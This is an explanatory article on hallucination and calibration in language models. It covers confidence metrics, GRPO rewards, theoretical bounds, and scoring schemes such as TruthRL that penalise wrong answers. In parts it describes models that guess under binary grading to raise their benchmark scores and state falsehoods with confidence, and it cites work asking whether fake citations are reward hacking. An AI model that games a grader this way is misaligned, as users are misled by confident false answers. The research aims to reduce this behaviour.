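# Training language models to check their answers and admit uncertainty

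## What are hallucination and calibration, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which, then generates text piece by piece. When someone asks it for a fact, it usually gives an answer, which sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Training methods meant to reduce hallucination teach a model to check its own draft, report how likely its answer is to be right, or write "I don't know".

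In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Some hallucinations contradict the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting legal research containing cases that a model had invented.

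Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty. It differs from refusing a dangerous request, which a model may do even when it can answer. A model that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless, so a count of false statements is hard to interpret without a count of correct answers.

Stated confidence is a middle ground between a flat answer and an abstention. The model writes its probability of being right as part of its response ("Canberra, 95%"). Researchers often call this verbalized confidence. They can also estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, from its internal activations, or from how often repeated attempts agree. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that stated confidence is practical because it takes one response and no access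 to the model's internals.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. One wrong answer at 70% doesn't show whether the model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers together.

### The stages of training

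Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next word, but *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) notes that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't use patterns to predict a stranger's birthday.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then rambled about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of both his terms and stopped.

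The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example responses word by word. This can teach the model the phrase "I don't know", but someone has to decide which questions should get that answer, and the right set differs from model to model. Researchers therefore try to locate the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 responses to each training question and classified a question as outside the boundary if none were correct.

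In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Sometimes the grader is a second model that has learned human preferences. For questions with a checkable answer, a program can compare the response with a reference answer. A binary reward only distinguishes correct responses from all others, so an abstention gets the same reward as a wrong answer, which is one reason ordinary training favours guessing. A ternary reward gives different values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

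### How GRPO turns rewards into a training signal

Many of the experiments on hallucination use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward on its own is hard to interpret, since 1 point on an easy question means less than 1 point on a hard one. Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO replaces that model with a comparison. It samples a group of responses to the same question (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), scores them all, and computes for each one an advantage:

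advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of every word in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every word in responses with a negative one. To prevent abrupt changes to the model, the algorithm caps how far a single update can push any word's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

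Suppose a model writes four responses to a question: one right, two wrong and one "I don't know". If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages each wrong answer.

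Wei and colleagues give the example of a smaller group with one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a binary reward, both get the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer scores −1. The average is −0.5, the advantages are +1 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer, and the update favours abstaining.

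Two features of this calculation matter for teaching a model to admit doubt. First, GRPO learns only from responses the model samples, so it can't reinforce "I don't know" if that answer never appears in a group. Second, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages of rare outcomes. If only one of 64 responses is right, its advantage is about 7.9. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for this reason, though Lambert warns that this gives less weight to hard questions that the model occasionally gets right, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

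### The common shape of the methods

Most of the methods train some part of the same sequence of steps. The model drafts an answer, checks the draft's claims and any sources it cites, and states any remaining doubt. It then gives the answer, revises it, abstains, or offers a safer alternative, and a grader scores the result.

A method doesn't have to include every step. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of how uncertain that answer was, and a number between 0 and 1. The reward depended on the answer and the number. Nothing scored the analysis directly, so it could improve only to the extent that better analysis led to better numbers. Which steps the reward covers matters for any such method, because a model may come to produce an unrewarded step only as a formality.

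### Scoring confidence

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the sum runs over all bins. Zero is perfect.

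The Brier score works answer by answer. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Again, lower is better. For example, a model might give ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and get six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 3.30. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 2.40. The Brier score is the average over all twenty answers, 5.70 / 20 = 0.285.

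A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check, because right and wrong answers get the same score. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for measuring discrimination as well as calibration, and *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point.

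The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

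The table adds a third invented model to the two above. All three give twenty answers and get twelve right.

| Invented model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | ten at 90%, six right; ten at 60%, six right | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| Constant | twenty at 60%, twelve right | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Discriminating | ten at 90%, nine right; ten at 30%, three right | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |

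ECE gives the constant and discriminating models the same score. AUROC does the same for the constant and overconfident models, because the overconfident model is equally accurate at both of its confidence levels. The Brier score distinguishes all three. Statisticians split it into a base amount that depends only on overall accuracy (0.24 for all three models), a penalty for miscalibration, and a reduction, called resolution, for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Miscalibration raises the overconfident model's score by 0.045, and resolution lowers the discriminating model's score by 0.09.

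Real confidence signals show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for a signal based on behavioural consensus, a difference within the noise. The consensus signal had more than twice the resolution. (The pooled ECE figures cover different questions for each signal, so the comparison is a rough one.)

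ECE is also easier to improve after training than AUROC. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the model. The researchers then fitted a correction that mapped each stated level to the accuracy observed at that level, and ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The correction could not raise AUROC, which was only 0.53 to 0.60, because it rescaled the numbers without reordering them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists further weaknesses of ECE. It changes with the number of bins, and a model that is nearly always right can score well by always stating high confidence.

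The Brier score also suits training because it rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score can also be computed for each response, as GRPO requires, whereas ECE can only be computed over a batch of answers.

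### Two quantities called "hallucination rate"

Papers use "hallucination rate" for two different fractions. *TruthRL* defines it as the share of all responses that are factually wrong. OpenAI likewise equates it with the error rate, which is the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a different denominator for its hallucination rate. It instructs each model to answer only if confident, and a grading model then sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. ("25" is partially correct if the question asked for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8.) The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partially correct answers and abstentions.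 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, keeps this formula.

With invented counts for 100 questions and no partial answers, the two rates can rank models in opposite orders:

| Invented model | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Error rate | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, rarely abstains | 80 | 4 | 16 | 16% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
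| Less informed, often abstains | 30 | 42 | 28 | 28% | 28 of 70 = 40% |

The well-informed model will give fewer false answers to questions like these, but when it lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one. The error rate depends on both how much a model knows and how often it abstains when it doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience rate comes closer to measuring restraint alone, but it can rise when a model learns more. If the less informed model learned the answers to 40 of the 42 questions on which it now abstains, its rate would rise from 40% to 93%, even though it would make exactly as many false statements as before.

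Published hallucination rates are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator. Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The 81% is a share of the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get right, so it gave false answers to about 49% of all questions. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The AA-Omniscience formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, which would turn that 26% into a hallucination rate of 33%.

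Both groups also publish a combined score. The Omniscience Index, now called the net score, is 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions. The default truthfulness score in *TruthRL* is also accuracy minus error rate. The well-informed model in the table would get 64 and the cautious one 2. A model that abstained on every question would get 0, which would have put it fourth among 36 models in the first round of AA-Omniscience.

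The phrase is also used in tests of summarizing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents AA-Omniscience alongside a leaderboard from the company Vectara, which measures how often models insert false information when they summarize a document they are given. The report shows Vectara rates from 1.8% to 5.4%, compared with 22% to 94% on AA-Omniscience, but cautions that the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

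## Why does ordinary training reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to two stages of training in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Pretraining leaves a model making some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training could remove them, but developers compare models mainly on tests where a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

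### From writing statements to judging them

The goal of pretraining is a model that matches how often each piece of text occurs in the language. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that comes close to this goal will make certain kinds of errors. A model could avoid errors by always abstaining or by reciting documents from an error-free training set, but it would then do badly at this goal.

Their proof connects writing to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The following bound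 then holds for the texts the model writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real language those texts make up. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

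The bound holds because each kind of misjudgement implies that the model also writes errors. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it will sometimes write that statement. If many valid statements are below the threshold, a calibrated model must give low-probability texts about as much total probability as they have in real language. The valid ones can account for only a little of it, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

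Suppose the only possible texts are 365 dates for one person's birthday, and the training data never mention the real one. The model therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date to be an error. It is right about the 364 wrong dates but wrong about the real one, which makes up half the test, so its misjudgement rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model would write a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

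### Facts that appear only once

The size of the problem depends on how many facts the training data leave out. Kalai and Vempala estimated this in their earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items in the sample that have appeared exactly once. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

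One example is a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People often write such sentences, so a good predictor of text should give them a reasonable probability, but nearly all the ones it makes up will be false. If half of such sentences in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the ones it writes.

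The 2025 paper extends the theorem to models that receive questions and can abstain. In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Base models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since the training data mention every capital many times. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

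error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). With s = 20%, δ = 0 and a billion examples, the lower bound on the error rate is about 19%. With a million examples it is about 8%, so the bound is strongest for very large training sets. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate barely above s.

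In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between hallucination, one-off facts and calibration.

### What the theorem does not imply

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the title of the earlier paper as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem calls a model "calibrated" if the claims it generates with a given probability make up about that share of real writing. This differs from calibration of stated confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" whenever it is unsure no longer matches real writing, so the theorem gives no useful lower limit on its errors, but any confidence it states can still be accurate.

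Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. In practice, developers already accept some loss of calibration after pretraining in exchange for fewer false statements.

The theorem also rests on assumptions about the facts. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that the theorem's guarantee that a calibrated model will hallucinate holds only if the share of facts missing from the training data exceeds an error term. That term grows with the size of the training set, and can make the bound uninformative, unless one also assumes that no unseen fact is far more common than the others.

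The theorem also doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Models are known for inventing references, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason why they must, because most papers appear many times online, in CVs, indexes and other papers' reference lists. Arithmetic errors aren't statistically necessary either, because a model could learn the rules instead of memorizing each sum.

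Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these errors to models that fit the task poorly. For example, language models read text in chunks called tokens, and splitting DEEPSEEK into D/EEP/SEE/K makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Other causes include falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that would take too much computation to solve.

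### How tests reward guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain on all the questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to go that far, because most tests use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Penalizing wrong answers can change this, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

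The result also applies to models that search the web, since a guess still has the higher expected score when a search finds nothing. Better knowledge won't eliminate the problem either, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading was. The ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, plus SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

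The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, the grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucinated answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a perfect calibration score.

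In OpenAI's post accompanying the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues show the effect on SimpleQA by comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini with an older model, o4-mini, which had slightly higher accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. For the 2026 version, they ran a similar comparison twice, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

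| Comparison on SimpleQA | Model | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 post | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 2025 post | o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| 2026 paper, questions alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 63.2% | 20.8% |
| 2026 paper, questions alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 2.6% | 76.8% |
| 2026 paper, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 1.5% | 76.7% |
| 2026 paper, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 0.4% | 79.3% |

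o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini when the models are given only the questions, but GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both have to guess. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first case therefore came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer an additional 62% (about) of the test questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. So roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, close to the 10% guess in the example above. A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would count this as an improvement, even though the error rate nearly quadrupled.

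### Human preferences and confident wording

Training on human preferences adds a separate pressure to guess. Its grader, called a reward model, learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. This training removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but there is good evidence that it also discourages hedging.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of training. The base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than they hedged. The researchers then looked at the human choices used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones that expressed certainty. They did not favour expressions of certainty,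 which were slightly more common in the responses they rejected.

The reward model also penalized hedging. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. But in another part of the study, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, so plain wording isn't neutral to readers.

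The human choices alone can't prove a bias against hedging, because people may hedge more when their answers are worse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and the top model in a standard ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the models compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, hedging the correct answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

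Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses and found that reward models consistently favoured whichever copy of a response had the higher score, even when human raters had rejected that response.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct wording, and removing it. Each reward model then favoured direct wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording where it had not. The reward models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, but the bias had hidden it.

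These reward models lower the score of a correct answer if it is hedged, so changing benchmarks would not remove this pressure. A binary grader gives no credit for "I don't know", but it usually accepts a correct answer that starts with a hedge.

### Lack of knowledge or bad incentives?

A model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one and answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues include both causes in their account but, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), don't separate them empirically. That paper tries to do so with an experiment on citations.

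The SimpleQA results give a partial answer for one model. Incentives can clearly make a large difference, since GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when the prompt told it to guess, even though it had the same knowledge in both runs. But even at the lower rate, a model with a strong tendency to abstain answered about one question in five incorrectly, and the experiment can't show whether it was guessing or had misjudged what it knew.

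The link between leaderboards and training is also less certain than the mathematics. The survey shows how benchmarks score answers, but not how much those scores affect developers' decisions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models that raise the scores. This is plausible, but developers can resist that pressure. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA while most leaderboards still used binary grading.

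Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation and attribute guessing to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words, must always produce some output, and has no internal state corresponding to "I don't know". On this view, a reward may change how often the model guesses but can't teach it to recognize a gap in its knowledge.

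As evidence, they point to their Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on two datasets, one about US rivers and one about philosophers, it let no false answers through.

This shows that an external check can work when a database covers the subject, but it doesn't show that training must fail. A model that has to produce output can still write "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov respond that this is just another learned phrase, but it is still useful if the model writes it in response to the right questions. In the 2026 runs, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with roughly 9% of the extra questions it answered when told to guess. It could hardly have sorted the questions so well without some signal of which answers were likely to be right.

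The transformer is also not needed to explain errors in pretraining, since Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to any model design. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they doubt that incentives can eliminate hallucination. The SimpleQA results show a large reduction in false answers, but many remain.

### Would different scoring be enough?

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks stay the same. A single test can stop a model from starting too many responses with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers its accuracy on nearly every other test. They therefore want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in each question.

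The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues tests this proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. With ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, because accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4.

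The method raised all four models' scores when a wrong answer lost 1 point and the question included this rule. Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30. All four also improved when the same penalty applied but was left out of the question, so the penalty alone was enough to make the method worthwhile. Stating the penalty is mainly useful for testing whether a model adjusts to different stakes.

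The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra method. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. Clear rules in the prompt were not enough to make these models cautious, which suggests that the scoring has to change during training as well as in the tests.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers also makes a test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. A wrong guess about an acronym matters much less than one about the weight limit of a lift, and in ordinary conversation the model has to infer that difference.

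## What happens when a wrong answer costs more than “I don't know”?

When wrong answers are penalized, guessing raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above a threshold, which can be calculated from the size of the penalty.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

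expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when its expected score is positive. This happens when p is above the answer threshold, L ÷ (1 + L).

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 (L = 3), and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. At 60%, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

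Chow published a general version of this rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining. The system should abstain whenever its best guess has a probability of 1 − c or less. Under the scoring above, a wrong answer scores 1 + L points below a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point below. Scaling these so that the penalty for an error is 1 gives c = 1 ÷ (1 + L), so the threshold 1 − c is again L ÷ (1 + L). A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), adds that the penalty for abstaining must be larger than for a right answer and smaller than for a wrong one. Binary grading doesn't meet this condition because it penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

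Some experiments fix the penalty at 1 point and vary the reward for abstaining, here called a. Answering then pays when p − (1 − p) > a, so the threshold is (1 + a) ÷ 2. Only the relative spacing of the three rewards matters, so every value of a has an equivalent penalty:

| Penalty L, if abstaining earns 0 | Reward a for abstaining, if a wrong answer loses 1 | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0% |
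| 0.33 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | −0.25 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.86 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 99% |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

A model can use the formula to decide whether to answer once it has an estimate of p, but the formula doesn't supply that estimate. If a model's internal signals give every answer a 90% chance of being correct, it will answer every question at L = 3, however often it is wrong.

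Kalai and colleagues propose confidence targets for tests, using the same formula in reverse. Each question includes an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty makes the answer threshold exactly t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. (For 75%, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

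Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target because people can't agree on how bad an error is across all uses. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more often scores better under some penalties, and a model that abstains more often scores better under others. If the question states the target, one model can be best at every target by answering when its chance of being right is above the target and abstaining otherwise, which they call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a confidence score.

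### Teaching abstention by example

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an older approach, sets no penalty for wrong answers. It had a model answer each training question once and put the questions whose answers matched the reference into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. It then fine-tuned the model on the reference answers, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. A variant replaced the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of uncertainty.

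R-Tuning worked well on questions with no valid answer, such as those that contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. Across three datasets of such questions, the three models trained with it refused 87% to 99% of the time. Versions with ordinary fine-tuning refused only 1% to 35% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. Results on answerable questions were mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For LLaMA-13B, the score rose from 51.9% to 68.9% on the subjects it had trained on in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For LLaMA-7B, the score fell from 78.1% to 74.6% on unfamiliar subjects in another dataset.

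Later papers that compare their methods with "R-Tuning" mostly use the variant that replaces the answer with "I don't know". In Wei and colleagues' version, a question gets that label only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong. This rule is lenient, because a question that the model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 256 attempts, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer it. Sorting questions by a single attempt is noisy, since a question the model gets right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of landing in the uncertain set.

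Either way, the labelling rule sets the threshold, regardless of how serious an error would be. The labels also stay fixed while training changes which questions the model can answer.

### TruthRL: a reward with three levels

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, so L is 1 and the answer threshold is 50%. The standard version doesn't need labels showing which questions are outside the model's knowledge, because each group of responses sampled in GRPO provides that information.

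For example, a group might contain one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. The rewards are +1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are +1.51 for the right answer, −0.90 for each wrong one and +0.30 for the abstention, so training makes both the right answer and abstaining more likely. If the group instead has two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average reward is +0.25 and the abstention's advantage is −0.30.

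In general, an abstention has a positive advantage when L times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones, or equivalently, when the share of attempted answers that were right is below L ÷ (1 + L). GRPO therefore applies the answer threshold to each question, using the model's current accuracy on that question as the estimate of p. As the first example shows, a single right answer in a group isn't always enough to discourage abstention. Wei and colleagues, however, describe every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, and abstentions in those groups did decline during training.

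Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two contain questions that require combining several facts. A larger model graded the responses against reference answers. In one setting the models saw retrieved documents, and in the other they relied on what they had learned in training.

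The comparison methods included prompting without further training, supervised fine-tuning on reference answers, and R-Tuning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on its own reasoning, choosing attempts that end in the right answer or, for questions outside the knowledge boundary, in "I don't know". RLHF uses human preferences, and RLKF uses preferences derived from how consistently the model answers. The last comparison was GRPO with a binary reward. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval:

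| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| RFT | 45.1% | 6.1% | 48.8% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 7.6% | 39.7% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

TruthRL more than halved the error rate and raised accuracy by 7.8 points. The accuracy gain probably came from practice at using the retrieved pages, since the binary reward raised accuracy even more. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary reward, but the error rate was also 20.1 points lower. The ternary reward is therefore better whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.18 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

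Without retrieval, accuracy fell. These averages cover all four datasets:

| Base model | Setting | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | With retrieval | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without retrieval | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With retrieval | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Without retrieval | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% |

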